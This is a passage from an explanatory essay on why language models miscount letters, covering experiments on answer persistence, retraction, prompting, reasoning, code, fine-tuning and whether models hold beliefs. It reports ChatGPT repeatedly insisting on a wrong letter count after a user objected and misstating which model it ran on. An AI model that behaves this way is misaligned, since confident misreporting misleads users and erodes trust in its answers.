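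*ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) describes the more recent exchange, from a video that a content creator called Husk posted on 13 September 2026. Husk asked ChatGPT's voice mode how many e's are in "seventeen". It said three, although there are four. It then spelled the word out correctly and still counted three. Husk objected several times, and at one point ChatGPT said "Alright" and went quiet. When he asked whether it now agreed, it replied that the answer was still three.

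ChatGPT had also told Husk that it was running on GPT-6, OpenAI's newest model at the time. An OpenAI employee replied to the video on X that voice mode still used an older model, GPT-Live-1. That model can pass difficult questions to a more powerful one, but the employee said it hadn't done so here. The video is therefore not evidence about GPT-6, and ChatGPT was also confidently wrong about which model it was. Husk asked why the model wouldn't pass a question on when a user tells it to check its answer, and the employee called this a good point.

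The answers "three" for "seventeen" and "two" for "strawberry" are both one too low, and both words contain one double letter. This fits the conjecture that models count a double letter once, but two anecdotes are very little evidence. In the voice exchange, the model had just spoken the letters one by one, so fragments of the written word can hardly be the whole explanation for its count.

### Consistency with an earlier answer

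Each new reply depends on the whole conversation so far, including the model's own answers. After the model has answered "two" twice, it is continuing a text in which "two" is already its stated answer. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested how much a model's earlier answers affect its later ones.

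Researchers asked models to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. They then gave each model advice, supposedly from another model with a stated accuracy, and asked for a final answer. The advice agreed with the first answer, contradicted it, or was blank. The researchers left the model's first answer visible in half of the tests and replaced it with "xx" in the rest. They couldn't make this comparison with people, who remember what they said.

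Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, changed its answer as follows:

| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contradicts the first answer | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| All three kinds of advice together | 32.5% | 13.1% |

Gemma never changed its answer when that answer was visible and the advice was blank. A user who asks "Are you sure?" also gives the model no new information, so ChatGPT's "Yes, I'm sure" in the August 2024 exchange is what we would expect from this result. GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1-preview also kept visible answers more often than hidden ones.

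In another test, Kumaran and colleagues asked a model which of two numbers was even, then replaced its answer with the wrong one. The model rejected the wrong answer 74.5% of the time but changed its own correct answers only 8.8% of the time, so it wasn't just copying the earlier answer. This suggests that a model can often abandon a mistake it can easily recognize. With letter counts, the model may have no reliable way to check the answer unless it writes out the letters, so the earlier answer probably has more influence.

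The same experiment also helps to explain why models sometimes give in too easily. If a model has confidence p in its first answer, and an adviser with accuracy a prefers the other option, Bayes' rule gives the first answer a new probability of

p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)a]

For p = 0.8 and a = 0.7, this is 0.24/0.38, or about 63%, so the model should keep its answer. It should switch only if p is below a. But when Gemma's first answer was hidden and 70% accurate advice contradicted that answer, Gemma usually switched unless its confidence was above 96%. Even when the adviser was right only half the time, which makes the advice worthless, Gemma usually switched unless its confidence was above 77%. On average, its confidence moved 2.58 times as far as it should under Bayes' rule when the advice contradicted its answer, and only 1.1 times as far when the advice agreed.

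The same model can therefore insist on an answer or retract it. Seeing its earlier answer makes the model less likely to change it, while an objection makes a change more likely, and the result depends on which effect is stronger. These experiments used questions about cities and advice with a stated accuracy, so the percentages won't carry over to a user who says that "strawberry" has three r's.

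### When models take an answer back

A model can also correct itself when no one has objected. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, collected wrong answers that three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters had given and could recognize as wrong. A model might name Hillary Clinton as a politician born in New York City, but give a different birthplace when asked about her directly. The researchers put the wrong answer back into the conversation and let the model continue. The models retracted the answer between 1.5% and 26% of the time, depending on the model and the type of question.

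Yang and Jia then trained a probe on other questions to tell correct answers from incorrect ones, and applied it to the hidden states just after each answer. The probe was better at predicting whether the model would retract an answer than whether the answer was true. They call what it detects the model's momentary belief. Shifting the hidden states towards "incorrect" made the models retract more than 70% of their answers, and shifting them towards "correct" made them retract almost none. So this state probably affects retraction and doesn't merely accompany it.

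Part of the effect came from the model continuing to write after its answer. On one set of questions, Llama 3.1 8B stopped straight after its answer 74% of the time. With the shift towards "incorrect", it almost always continued, often adding facts that could expose the mistake. A model that answers only "two" adds no such facts. However, Yang and Jia studied factual questions, and nobody has shown that the same state controls whether models retract letter counts.

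Training can change how readily a model retracts an answer. Yang and Jia trained models to retract wrong answers and stand by correct ones, and the models learned to do so on similar questions. When developers train a model to respond to users who object, they could likewise make it more stubborn or more compliant. Such training may plausibly have affected the recorded exchanges, but we can't tell from them how OpenAI trained the models involved, and neither Kumaran and colleagues nor Yang and Jia isolated the effect of such training.

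### Explanations made up afterwards

An explanation that follows the number can't have produced it, but the explanation can easily contain new mistakes that support the number. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) built three sets of questions on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then justified it with at least one false claim. When the researchers presented such claims separately, ChatGPT recognized 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 recognized 87%. They call this "hallucination snowballing". The models are old and the questions weren't about letters, but ChatGPT's statement that the combined word has fewer r's than its parts looks similar.

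The steps a model writes before its final number don't always determine that number either. Dang and colleagues cite several earlier experiments in which models wrote reasoning to justify an answer they had already settled on, or changing the reasoning had little effect on the answer.

*REL* (2024) includes a possible case with "strawberry". A Llama model with 3 billion parameters, trained to reason step by step, spelled the word correctly as S-T-R-A-W-B-E-R-R-Y. It then listed the r's as "R-R-Y" and counted two. It checked the spelling twice more and reached the same answer each time. The ordinary version also answered "two", without any reasoning, so the reasoning model may have picked out letters to fit a number it was already likely to give. Or it may have copied only the end of the word and missed the earlier r. One example isn't enough to tell which happened.

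### Counting three and then doubting it

The clearest evidence that an early guess persists comes from models that count correctly and then express doubt. In a reasoning trace that Dang and colleagues print, the model spells "strawberry" and raises the possibility that it added an extra r. It rechecks the letters and counts three r's, but then writes, "Wait, but I think I might be making a mistake here".

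Dang and colleagues attribute such doubts to the model's immediate guess. To measure the guess, they cut off the reasoning before it began and collected 64 direct answers to each question. For letter counts, they then took the average distance between these answers and the one the model reached by reasoning. On the Chinese letter-counting questions, the half with the larger distances led to longer reasoning:

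| Model | Smaller distance (tokens of output) | Larger distance (tokens of output) | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 557 | 736 | 32% |
| QwQ-32B | 716 | 866 | 21% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 944 | 1,229 | 30% |

Difficult words could cause both bad guesses and long reasoning. Dang and colleagues reply that the models took about as long to reach their first answer whether or not the guess was close, and that the extra text came afterwards. Their experiment training models on false statements is better evidence of a cause. After that training, the reasoning was 455 tokens long, compared with 356 after training on unrelated false statements. Training on true statements shortened it to 412 tokens, compared with 601 after training on unrelated true ones.

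Dang and colleagues also deleted the question as soon as the 14-billion-parameter model had reached its first answer. This cut the later reasoning on letter-counting questions by 31% in English and 36% in Chinese, and accuracy fell by no more than 0.6 percentage points. They conclude that rereading the question revives the original guess. As support, they report that attention to the question rose to more than four times its usual level when the model was about to express doubt. But a model also has to look back at the word to check its count, and it can't do so once the question is gone. The deletion therefore shows that much of the checking was unnecessary, but it is weaker evidence that the original guess caused the checking.

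## What prompts, reasoning, code and retraining change

Writing out the steps usually improves a model's answer, although some models count three r's in "strawberry" while reasoning and then doubt the result. Users can also reword the question or ask for a program that counts the letters, and developers can add instructions to a product or train the model further. A remedy that works may point to the cause of the error, but only if we know what it gives the model. A calculator, for example, gives the right answer both to someone who never learned to multiply and to someone who is tired, so its success doesn't show why they needed help.

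### Rewording the question

The smallest change is to ask the same question in other words, which tells the model nothing new about the letters. Xu and Ma wrote four paraphrases of their question about letter occurrences. They also had Anthropic's Claude write a longer version, from which they removed any request for step-by-step reasoning. The percentages of correct answers on their 500 words were as follows:

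| Wording | GPT-4o | Llama 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original: "How many r's in the word …?" | 82.4 | 34.6 |
| "How many times does the letter … appear" | 91.6 | 26.4 |
| "Can you count the number of …" | 89.6 | 55.4 |
| "How many … can be found in" | 91.2 | 24.6 |
| "How often does the letter … show up" | 93.4 | 40.4 |
| Longer instructions by Claude | 85.2 | 22.4 |

Xu and Ma's figures support the claim that no wording helps every model, which is weaker than their conclusion that the failures have nothing to do with phrasing. GPT-4o was more accurate with each of the five alternative wordings than with the original, by up to 11 percentage points, or 55 of the 500 words. Llama 3 was more than twice as accurate with its best wording as with its worst. Xu and Ma also cite earlier work by Ball and colleagues, who found that GPT-4's accuracy at counting letters depended on how they phrased the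 question.

Part of the effect may come from how much the model writes. Xu and Ma left the models free to add steps before the number, and "Can you count" may encourage that more than "How many". Claude's version asked for a concise sentence stating the count, and it produced Llama 3's lowest score and the smallest of GPT-4o's five gains. The clearest case is the question about how many different letters a word has, where Claude's version told the model to reply with only the number. GPT-4o's score fell from 89.2% to 52.8% and Llama 3's from 57.8% to 21.6%. Claude's version of the word-length question had no such restriction, and both models improved, Llama 3 from 74.6% to 96.8%.

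Rewording a prompt doesn't add a word's letters to the input, so when it helps, the model must already have had enough information to answer. GPT-4o therefore made at least some of its errors on words whose spelling it had learned in training.

### Worked examples

A user can also put solved questions before the real one. Xu and Ma gave the models four or eight such examples. The open models improved on letter occurrences, and eight examples helped more than four, although the paper describes the improvement as large in one place and slight in another. The examples made GPT-4o and most of the open models worse on the questions about substrings and different letters.

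Examples show the model what a reply should look like and which answers are common. Learning which answers are common could explain much of the gain. "One" was the right answer for most of Xu and Ma's words, so most examples drawn at random would also have had a count of one. A model that learned from them to favour "one", instead of counts that were less often right, would score higher without counting any better.

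Larni and colleagues report that adding examples to the prompt produced both gains and losses in newer models. The 31-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 gave the right length for 87.8% of strings without examples, 92.0% with one, and 96.2% with four. A 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 fell from 95.0% to 85.0% with four examples at recognizing palindromes, strings that read the same in both directions. Nearly all of its errors with four examples came from the 14.8% of replies that contained no usable answer. The examples apparently disrupted how the model replied, and its judgement of palindromes may have been as good as before.

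### Spelling the word and keeping a tally

Asking for a chain of thought changes the task much more. Here is a full count of the r's in "strawberry", with each row standing for something the model writes:

| Letter written | Is it an r? | Count so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| s | no | 0 |
| t | no | 0 |
| r | yes | 1 |
| a | no | 1 |
| w | no | 1 |
| b | no | 1 |
| e | no | 1 |
| r | yes | 2 |
| r | yes | 3 |
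| y | no | 3 |

To write each row, the model has to produce the next letter, compare it with r, and either repeat the last count or add one. The letter and the count are then in the text, usually as separate tokens, and the model can read them when it writes the next row. At the end, it only has to copy the last count. It never needs information about all ten letters at once.

Separating the letters and keeping a tally both matter. A model that spells the word but keeps no tally still has to add up the r's inside its layers. ChatGPT's voice mode spelled "seventeen" correctly and still counted three e's instead of four. A tally without separate letters isn't enough either, since GPT-4o mini came close to 100% on Zhang and colleagues' short strings only with both. Spelling a word out also helps with other letter tasks. Hou and colleagues describe as effective a "divide-and-conquer" method by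 Xiong and colleagues, in which a model spells out a word before changing its letters.

The procedure is only as reliable as its steps. If a model writes each letter correctly with probability p and updates each count correctly with probability q, and no errors cancel out, it gets a ten-letter word right with probability

(p × q)¹⁰

This is about 82% when p and q are both 99%, and about 98% when both are 99.9%. A model that drops an r while spelling will count the remaining two correctly and answer "two". This may be one reason written steps help large models more reliably than small ones.

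Xu and Ma compared four ways of asking for reasoning with a request to answer directly. Each greatly improved the results on all four of their questions, and GPT-4o's accuracy approached 100%. In one of their examples, Llama 3 answered "2" when asked how many a's are in "confusable", whether it had to reply with just a number or could reply freely. When asked for reasoning, it spelled the word and counted one. In another example, it answered that "Elvp" is part of "Elvis" until it wrote out the letters of both.

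Self-consistency most reliably gave the best results. In this method, the model reasons through the question several times and the most common answer is used. If each attempt is right 80% of the time, independently of the others, the majority of five attempts is right about 94% of the time. But voting only removes errors that vary between attempts. If each attempt is right 40% of the time and all the wrong ones agree, the majority is right only about 32% of the time. Xu and Ma used five attempts and found no clear benefit from adding more.

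They take the success of reasoning as a sign that the models already have the knowledge and skills to count letters. Their separate argument against the tokenization explanation relies on their experiments with single-letter input. The success of reasoning doesn't strengthen that argument, because reasoning should help whether the difficulty is tokenization or counting in a single pass. When a model reasons, it spells the word, which gives it single-letter tokens, and writes down each total, so it doesn't have to count in a single pass.

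If a model spells "strawberry" with all three r's, it has learned enough in training to produce the third one, at least when it writes the letters in order. Its direct answer of "two" therefore can't come from having learned the wrong spelling, which counts against one version of the missing-information explanation.

### When more reasoning stops helping

Reasoning models write such steps without a request, often at great length. Many recent models also let the user switch reasoning on or off, so researchers can compare one model with itself. Larni and colleagues did this with Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B and with Gemma 4 31B. With four worked examples in the prompt, the models gave these percentages of correct answers, over English words and random strings together:

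| Task | Qwen, reasoning off | Qwen, reasoning on | Gemma, reasoning off | Gemma, reasoning on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length of a string | 98.0 | 100.0 | 96.2 | 96.2 |
| Whether a letter is present | 98.1 | 99.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Longest string in a list | 97.5 | 96.5 | 98.5 | 98.5 |
| Whether a string is a palindrome | 95.2 | 88.6 | 93.2 | 93.2 |
| Fewest changes that turn one string into another | 32.8 | 29.8 | 37.5 | 39.5 |

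With reasoning on, Qwen did slightly better on the length question, answering all 400 items correctly, but worse on palindromes. The drop on palindromes is too large to be chance. The published figures imply that Qwen was right on 55 strings only with reasoning off and on 2 strings only with it on. Nearly all of the drop came from true palindromes, of which Qwen recognized 90.8% without reasoning and 77.2% with it. It correctly rejected almost every other string in both settings.

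When the prompt contained no examples, written reasoning raised Qwen's score on palindromes from 91.9% to 95.5%. Reasoning hurt performance only when the prompt included examples, which showed answers without steps. These examples may have led the model to cut its reasoning short or check less carefully, although nobody has tested this. Larni and colleagues suggest that written reasoning interferes with tasks a model can already do, but the improvement without examples counts against that explanation.

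Larni and colleagues conclude from Gemma's nearly identical results that reasoning added nothing useful to the easier tasks. But they report an average of zero reasoning tokens for Gemma, so the model may not have reasoned at all. They also report zero on several tasks for GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model that they ran only with reasoning on, so the software may have failed to record the reasoning.

The third finding, that reasoning clearly helped DeepSeek-R1, is less secure. The "non-thinking" setting left this model's reasoning on and only stopped the software from keeping track of it. In that setting, 37.7% of the model's replies were unusable, compared with 2.7% in the other setting. The low scores may be due more to unusable replies than to missing reasoning.

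Unlike these tasks, Dang and colleagues' Chinese questions are about how often a letter occurs. Reasoning made DeepSeek-R1 far more accurate on them.

Hou and colleagues tested how reasoning affects practical tasks that depend on single characters. Their 1,700 test items included reconstructing a text from a log of keystrokes, finding five stones in a row on a board drawn with characters, restoring text with disguised letters, and drawing tables with straight columns. They compared DeepSeek-V3 with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and OpenAI's o4-mini at a low and a high reasoning budget. The scores are percentages:

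| Task | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | o4-mini, low | o4-mini, high |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text from keystrokes | 0.0 | 94.0 | 95.0 | 98.0 |
| Five stones on a diagonal | 30.0 | 81.0 | 42.0 | 97.0 |
| Disguised letters | 70.0 | 77.0 | 20.0 | 47.0 |
| Straight table columns | 41.0 | 23.9 | 34.0 | 59.0 |

Reasoning used many more tokens. On the keystroke tasks, DeepSeek-V3 used 21 tokens on average and DeepSeek-R1 used 2,102. On the board, o4-mini used about 2,100 tokens at the low budget and 13,000 at the high one. Hou and colleagues found that the large reasoning models gained by splitting tokens into characters in their written steps. The tables are an exception to their claim that these models consistently outperform the others. DeepSeek-R1 aligned the columns less often than DeepSeek-V3, and GPT-5 scored 0.66 for the tables' contents, compared with 0.95 for GPT-4.

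Smaller models often gained nothing from reasoning. On questions about a map from the puzzle game Sokoban, an ordinary Qwen model with 7 billion parameters scored 29%, using about 41 tokens per reply. A reasoning model of the same size, trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, scored 11%, using 2,839 tokens per reply. At 32 billion parameters, the reasoning model did better, scoring 69% against the ordinary model's 37%. A small model can make a mistake in an early step and build on it through the rest of a long reply, as we would expect from the calculation with p and q.

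More reasoning can also make the same model less accurate. Hou and colleagues fixed the length of the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's reasoning on tasks such as writing the complementary strand of a DNA sequence. They inserted a word such as "Wait" when the model was about to stop early, and cut it off when it went on too long. Accuracy rose at first, peaked at about 2,048 tokens, and then fell considerably. This curve comes from one small model and one group of tasks, and reasoning forced past the model's stopping point may differ from reasoning it would have written anyway. Still, the curve fits the doubts that Dang and colleagues recorded after models had already counted correctly.

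Models usually fail at some letter tasks even when they write out the steps. Larni and colleagues asked models for the characters between two given positions in a text of 200 to 500 words, which requires counting, sometimes into the thousands. The best model, GPT-OSS-20B, got 6.75% right. Larni and colleagues recommend using ordinary program code for such tasks.

### Writing and running code

Running a program avoids the problem almost completely. In Python, `"strawberry".count("r")` returns 3. The model has to choose the right operation and copy the word and the letter into it. Copying doesn't require information about the spelling, because the model can reproduce the tokens it received. Software then turns the tokens back into text, and Python examines the characters one by one.

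Xu and Ma tested this with open models that developers had trained further on program code. They showed the models sample programs, asked for a program that answers the question, and ran it. The programs solved the counting tasks perfectly or nearly so. When asked the same questions in plain English, the same models failed much as their general-purpose counterparts did. Models with extra training in mathematics did no better.

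A program both identifies the letters and adds them up, so its success can't show which step goes wrong when a model answers directly. It does show that these models can work out what the question asks, since a model that misread the question would write the wrong program. But they still fail when they answer in plain English, so being able to write a counting program doesn't give a model the ability to carry it out in its layers.

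Programs introduce small risks. For example, Python distinguishes capitals from lowercase letters, so `"DEEPSEEK".count("d")` returns 0. Code also helps only if the user knows it is an option or the product uses it automatically.

### Instructions and routing

Developers can build these remedies into a product without changing the model. One way is to use a system prompt, which is text that the developer places before every conversation and that users normally don't see. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company uses them on its website and in its mobile apps to supply the current date and encourage certain behaviour.

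One version of Claude's system prompt told it to think step by step when asked to count words, letters or characters, to count explicitly by "assigning a number to each", and only then to answer. O'Reilly's *Unpacking Claude's System Prompt* quotes the instruction and describes it as a hedge against questions such as how many r's are in "raspberry". Numbering makes sense because if the model writes "r1, r2, r3", the last number is the answer and the model doesn't have to add up a total separately.

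*Comparing System Prompts Across Claude Versions* (2025) treats the instruction as a quick fix for Claude 3.7. It infers from the two prompts that Claude 4 no longer needed the instruction because Anthropic had almost certainly trained the new model to count step by step. But Anthropic could have dropped the instruction for another reason, such as thinking letter counting was too rare to deserve space in every conversation.

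Anthropic's changes to these prompts don't apply to its API, the interface through which other companies and most researchers use the models. So the same Claude model could count step by step in the app but answer directly in a researcher's test. Because a published error rate is measured under particular instructions, users of the app may see a different rate.

Another option is routing, in which a product passes some questions to a stronger model or a tool. Its main weakness is that the product may not pass on a question when it should. In the voice exchange about "seventeen" that Landymore describes, the voice model could have handed the question over but didn't, even after repeated objections. Letter-counting questions are awkward for any system that routes by apparent difficulty, because they are short, involve common words, and are trivial for a person. Landymore adds that few users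 know which model is answering them. When a product answers correctly after handing a question over, the answer is no evidence about the model that would otherwise have answered.

### Training on letter tasks

A developer can also change the model itself through fine-tuning, a further round of training on examples of a particular task. Xu and Ma fine-tuned Llama 3 separately on each of their four questions, with 10,000 examples for each. The first row below is the original model, and the other rows show the percentages of correct answers after each kind of training:

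| Trained on | Letter occurrences | Substring | Word length | Different letters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No extra training | 34.6 | 58.2 | 74.6 | 57.8 |
| Letter occurrences | 70.4 | 54.9 | 64.4 | 35.0 |
| Substring | 30.6 | 58.3 | 76.2 | 31.4 |
| Word length | 28.2 | 56.6 | 74.2 | 22.8 |
| Different letters | 45.0 | 56.4 | 39.4 | 87.2 |

Training on counting letter occurrences doubled the score on that task. The result is still modest, because a program that always answers "one" would get at least 78% of these words right. Training on substrings or word length didn't improve even the skill it targeted.

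The gain on letter occurrences probably carries over to new words. Xu and Ma don't state that they kept the test words out of training, but their source, the NLTK word list, makes a large overlap unlikely. Larni and colleagues report that the list has 236,736 entries. If Xu and Ma drew both sets from it at random, only about 4% of the test words would have been among the 10,000 training words. Memorized answers could then explain at most a small part of the 36-percentage-point increase.

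The gain didn't carry over to the other questions. Accuracy fell by 10 points on word length and 23 points on different letters, whereas both should have risen if training had given the model better information about spelling. The only clear transfer was from training on different letters, which raised accuracy on letter occurrences by 10 points. Training on letter occurrences also lowered Llama 3's score on a test of following instructions from 68.6% to 64.5%, although the model improved slightly on two of the six general tests.

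Xu and Ma wrote reasoning steps into the training answers, so the model may mainly have learned to write out one procedure. In that case, the increase is partly due to chain of thought. To find out whether fine-tuning can improve direct answers, they would have had to train the model on answers that contained only the number and forbid reasoning steps in the test. Garcia came closer to this by retraining the digit weights in Qwen3-8B, but the near-perfect score depended on restricting the output to nine digits.

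Developers can make a deeper change by training a model on bytes or on varied splits of words. These methods change how the model learns about letters in the first place, so they can't easily repair a finished model.

### "At long last"

On 28 April 2026, OpenAI's ChatGPT account on X posted a picture with the words "at long last", announcing that ChatGPT could now count the r's in "strawberry", the most famous example of the error. OpenAI also claimed progress on another well-known failure. When users said that they wanted to wash their car and that the car wash was only 50 metres away, ChatGPT had tended to recommend walking, even though they needed to bring the car.

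Users soon tried other words. Nathan Espinoza replied with a screenshot in which ChatGPT found one r in "cranberry". The word has three, one in "cran" and two in "berry", just like "strawberry". 9to5Google's *ChatGPT finally knows how many ‘R’s are in ‘strawberry’* confirmed that ChatGPT now answered both advertised questions correctly, but reported that it repeatedly gave one r for "cranberry".

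TechRadar's *ChatGPT just announced it can finally pass the simple* (2026) reports a test in which GPT-5.5 correctly counted three r's in "strawberry" but wrongly counted two in "cranberry". When the reporter questioned the second answer, ChatGPT's reply acknowledged a "counting error". It also still recommended walking to the car wash. 24tv.ua's *ChatGPT наконец-то может ответить на вопрос, который был ему не под силу* notes that OpenAI's post didn't name a model. The company had introduced GPT-5.5 only five days before the post.

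All three outlets suspected that OpenAI had hard-coded the answer. None of them had evidence beyond the failures on similar questions, and a right answer to one famous question can come about in several ways:

- The software around the model recognizes the question and returns a stored reply.
- The system prompt contains the answer or an instruction on how to count.
- OpenAI trained the model on this question, or on a set of questions that included it.
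- The model learned the answer from the web, where by 2026 a great many pages stated that "strawberry" has three r's.
- The model has become better at counting letters in general but still makes mistakes.

Only the first of these is hard-coding in the usual sense. The car wash question is weak evidence against hard-coding, because a stored reply should have worked for TechRadar too. But the reporter may have worded the question differently, or the change may not have reached his account. The fourth wouldn't require OpenAI to do anything, and Dang and colleagues' training on true statements about letter counts suggests it is possible.

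### Why a sibling word is a better test

"Cranberry" is a good test because it has nearly the same length as "strawberry", the same number of r's and the same ending, but until April 2026 far fewer people had written about its letters. A model that has learned a procedure for counting letters should do about equally well on both words. If it has learned only that "strawberry" has three r's, it should be right about "strawberry" and no better than before on "cranberry".

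One sibling isn't enough, because the right answer for "cranberry" is also three. A model could pass by learning to answer "three" for anything that ends in "berry". A third word with a different count rules that out:

| What the model has learned | strawberry (3) | cranberry (3) | gooseberry (2) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The answer for "strawberry" | 3 | Same answer as before | Same answer as before |
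| "Three" for every berry | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| A reliable procedure | 3 | 3 | 2 |

GPT-5.5's answers of three and two rule out the second and third rows. They fit the first row, but they also fit an unreliable procedure. If a model counts the r's correctly in 85% of words, as GPT-4o did in Conde and colleagues' test, and its errors on different words are independent, it would get "strawberry" right and "cranberry" wrong about 13% of the time (0.85 × 0.15) without having memorized anything.

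The "cranberry" error is weaker evidence because many users were looking for a word that ChatGPT would get wrong, and those who found none had little to post. A model with a 15% chance of error on each word would have a 96% chance of at least one error across 20 different words (1 − 0.85²⁰). 9to5Google got the same wrong answer several times, so the error on this word was stable in its tests, but that doesn't show how many other words had the same problem. Measuring that would require choosing the sibling words before seeing any answers, asking about each of them many times, and comparing the error rate with the one for "strawberry".

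The comparison also has to hold constant whether the model answers directly or writes out steps first. A model might answer "strawberry" from memory but need written steps for "cranberry", so it would get both right with reasoning on and miss "cranberry" with it off. TechRadar's report names the model but doesn't mention whether it reasoned before answering.

Sibling words also become less useful as tests once they are well known. "Cranberry" has been in news reports since April 2026, so later models may have learned its count from them. Less familiar words such as "barberry", which also has three r's, will work until they become popular examples too. Misspellings and random strings stay useful for longer because the supply is almost unlimited, but they split into different tokens, and the model has not learned how they are spelled. A model that fails on them may therefore still have a procedure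 that works for ordinary words.

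## Whether the wrong answer expresses a belief

Testing a model on sibling words such as "cranberry" helps show whether it has memorized an answer or can work it out. People form beliefs, true and false, in both ways. A child may believe that "strawberry" has three r's because a teacher told her or because she counted them. Whether ChatGPT believed its answer "two" is therefore a different question from how well it could count, and it depends on what a belief is.

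### What it takes to believe something

To believe something is, roughly, to take it to be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes several accounts of what this involves.

Representationalists hold that a believer has an inner representation of the thing believed. In Jerry Fodor's version, the mind works with sentences in an internal language, a little like a computer's machine language. To count as a belief, the sentence "strawberry has two r's" must be ready for use in reasoning and decisions. Having it in the mind isn't enough, because the same sentence could be part of a wish or a supposition.

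For dispositionalists, to believe that "strawberry" has two r's is to be disposed to act and react accordingly. A café owner with this belief would say "two" when asked and order two R's for her sign. Eric Schwitzgebel's version also includes private reactions, such as surprise when the sign turns out to be one letter short. Dispositionalists treat the mechanism behind these dispositions as secondary. They would credit an alien that behaved like any other tax lawyer and football fan with beliefs about tax and football, whatever was in its head.

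Interpretationists start from an observer trying to make sense of behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates Daniel Dennett's view with a woman who boards up her windows, makes phone calls and stocks up on provisions. We can easily predict such behaviour if we assume she believes a hurricane may be coming, and for Dennett, having the belief is nothing more than fitting such a pattern. Donald Davidson imagines someone working out a stranger's unknown language, which requires attributing beliefs and desires to the stranger. Both accept that two interpretations may sometimes fit equally well, and that there may then be no fact about which is right.

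Saying "two" is not enough for belief on any of these accounts, since an actor can say it on stage without believing it. The belief also doesn't have to exist before the question. Most people have never thought about the number of r's in "strawberry" and form a view when someone asks. A model could likewise form a belief during a conversation without having a stored count.

### Evidence that models have beliefs

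*AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that all viable interpretationist theories, and what it calls narrow dispositionalist ones, predict that language agents (systems that use a language model to plan and act) have beliefs. Schwitzgebel's version of dispositionalism is harder to satisfy because it also considers feelings such as surprise, and nobody knows whether a model can feel surprise. The paper also notes that the simplest kind of interpretationism may imply that thermometers have beliefs, and that some interpretationists add further conditions to avoid this.

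Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turned the interpretationist idea into an experiment. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case they asked 16 different questions. Some asked how likely something was, and others asked for a decision, such as whether to test the patient or accept a bet. They then tried to explain all 16 answers to a case with a single number z between 0 and 1, which stands for how strongly the model believes, say, that the patient has kidney disease. For a yes-or-no decision, their formula is

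log-odds of "yes" = α + β × log-odds of z

where α and β belong to the question, z belongs to the case, and β is positive, so that a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. If a model's answers don't hang together, no single number will predict them.

For the most capable models, the single number z that Smolin and Wilder estimated from some answers ranked the remaining ones correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Weaker models were much less predictable. These results make it reasonable to describe the best models of 2026 as having beliefs about such cases, at least for purposes of prediction, though Smolin and Wilder didn't ask about letters. The support is weaker for the models that made "strawberry" famous in 2024, since they conclude that this description doesn't necessarily suit early models.

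### Text without belief

Murray Shanahan has argued that a basic language model doesn't really know anything, because sequence prediction is all it fundamentally does. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) report this argument in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* and object that it confuses a system's goal with how the system reaches that goal. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, and humans still keep track of what is true because doing so helps. A model could similarly keep track of the truth because that helps it predict text. Their reply shows that models could have beliefs but leaves open whether any do.

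Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, offers a subtler scepticism, which attributes beliefs to the characters a model plays. He trained a small model on an artificial encyclopedia with three types of author. The first type believed a set of statements A, the second believed a different set B, and the third believed everything in both, including the contradictions. The model learned to continue each article in keeping with its author, and a probe could identify the author's type from the hidden state with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the hidden state to the average for the first type, 89% of the output consisted of statements from A. The model as a whole had no consistent view of this small world, but it could write as any of the three types of author.

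On this account, the model says "two" because that fits the character it is playing. But the character in a ChatGPT conversation is a helpful and knowledgeable assistant, who would say "three". Role play explains the wrong number only if the training text contains characters who say "two", as the conjecture about spelling advice supposes, or if the model plays the assistant badly. It also leaves open whether the character believes that there are two r's.

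A model could also hold the belief only within a single conversation. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times and asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers to a case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. If a model says "two" in one conversation and "three" in another, it may have different beliefs in the two conversations, just as two people with the same education can disagree.

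### Whether truth and coherence are standards for a model

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are language models rational?*, give a different argument against belief. They grant that models represent the world, but argue that the representations formed in initial training aren't beliefs. A belief is defective if it is false, whereas there is nothing wrong with imagining that you are the head chef at a French restaurant when you aren't. Initial training only rewards a language model for predicting text, so a false representation that helps with prediction isn't defective. Truth is therefore not the standard for these representations, as it would be if they were beliefs.

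They limit this conclusion to models that have had no further training. Developers of products such as ChatGPT also train the model on human ratings of its replies. When raters reward truthful answers, truth can become a standard for the model's representations, which makes them beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that raters can only reward what they themselves take to be true. This hardly matters for letter counts, which any rater can check, although we don't know whether GPT-4o's raters saw many questions about letters.

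Whether a model ought to be coherent depends on the same distinction. Hofweber and colleagues call a toaster arational because norms of rationality don't apply to it, and a person with contradictory beliefs irrational because the person violates norms that do apply. A model that only imitates text from the internet has no reason to avoid contradictions, since that text is full of them, but a model trained to be truthful does, because contradictory statements can't all be true. On this view, it would be a failure of rationality if ChatGPT answered "two" and also spelled the word with three r's. However, training for truthfulness doesn't erase the earlier training, and Hofweber and colleagues point out that a contradiction may simply reflect the text the model learned from.

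They also propose a way to measure how strongly a model believes a claim p. The researcher asks "Is it the case that p?" and adds up the probabilities of all replies that agree, A(p), and of all replies that disagree, D(p). The strength of belief, or credence, is

cr(p) = A(p) / (A(p) + D(p))

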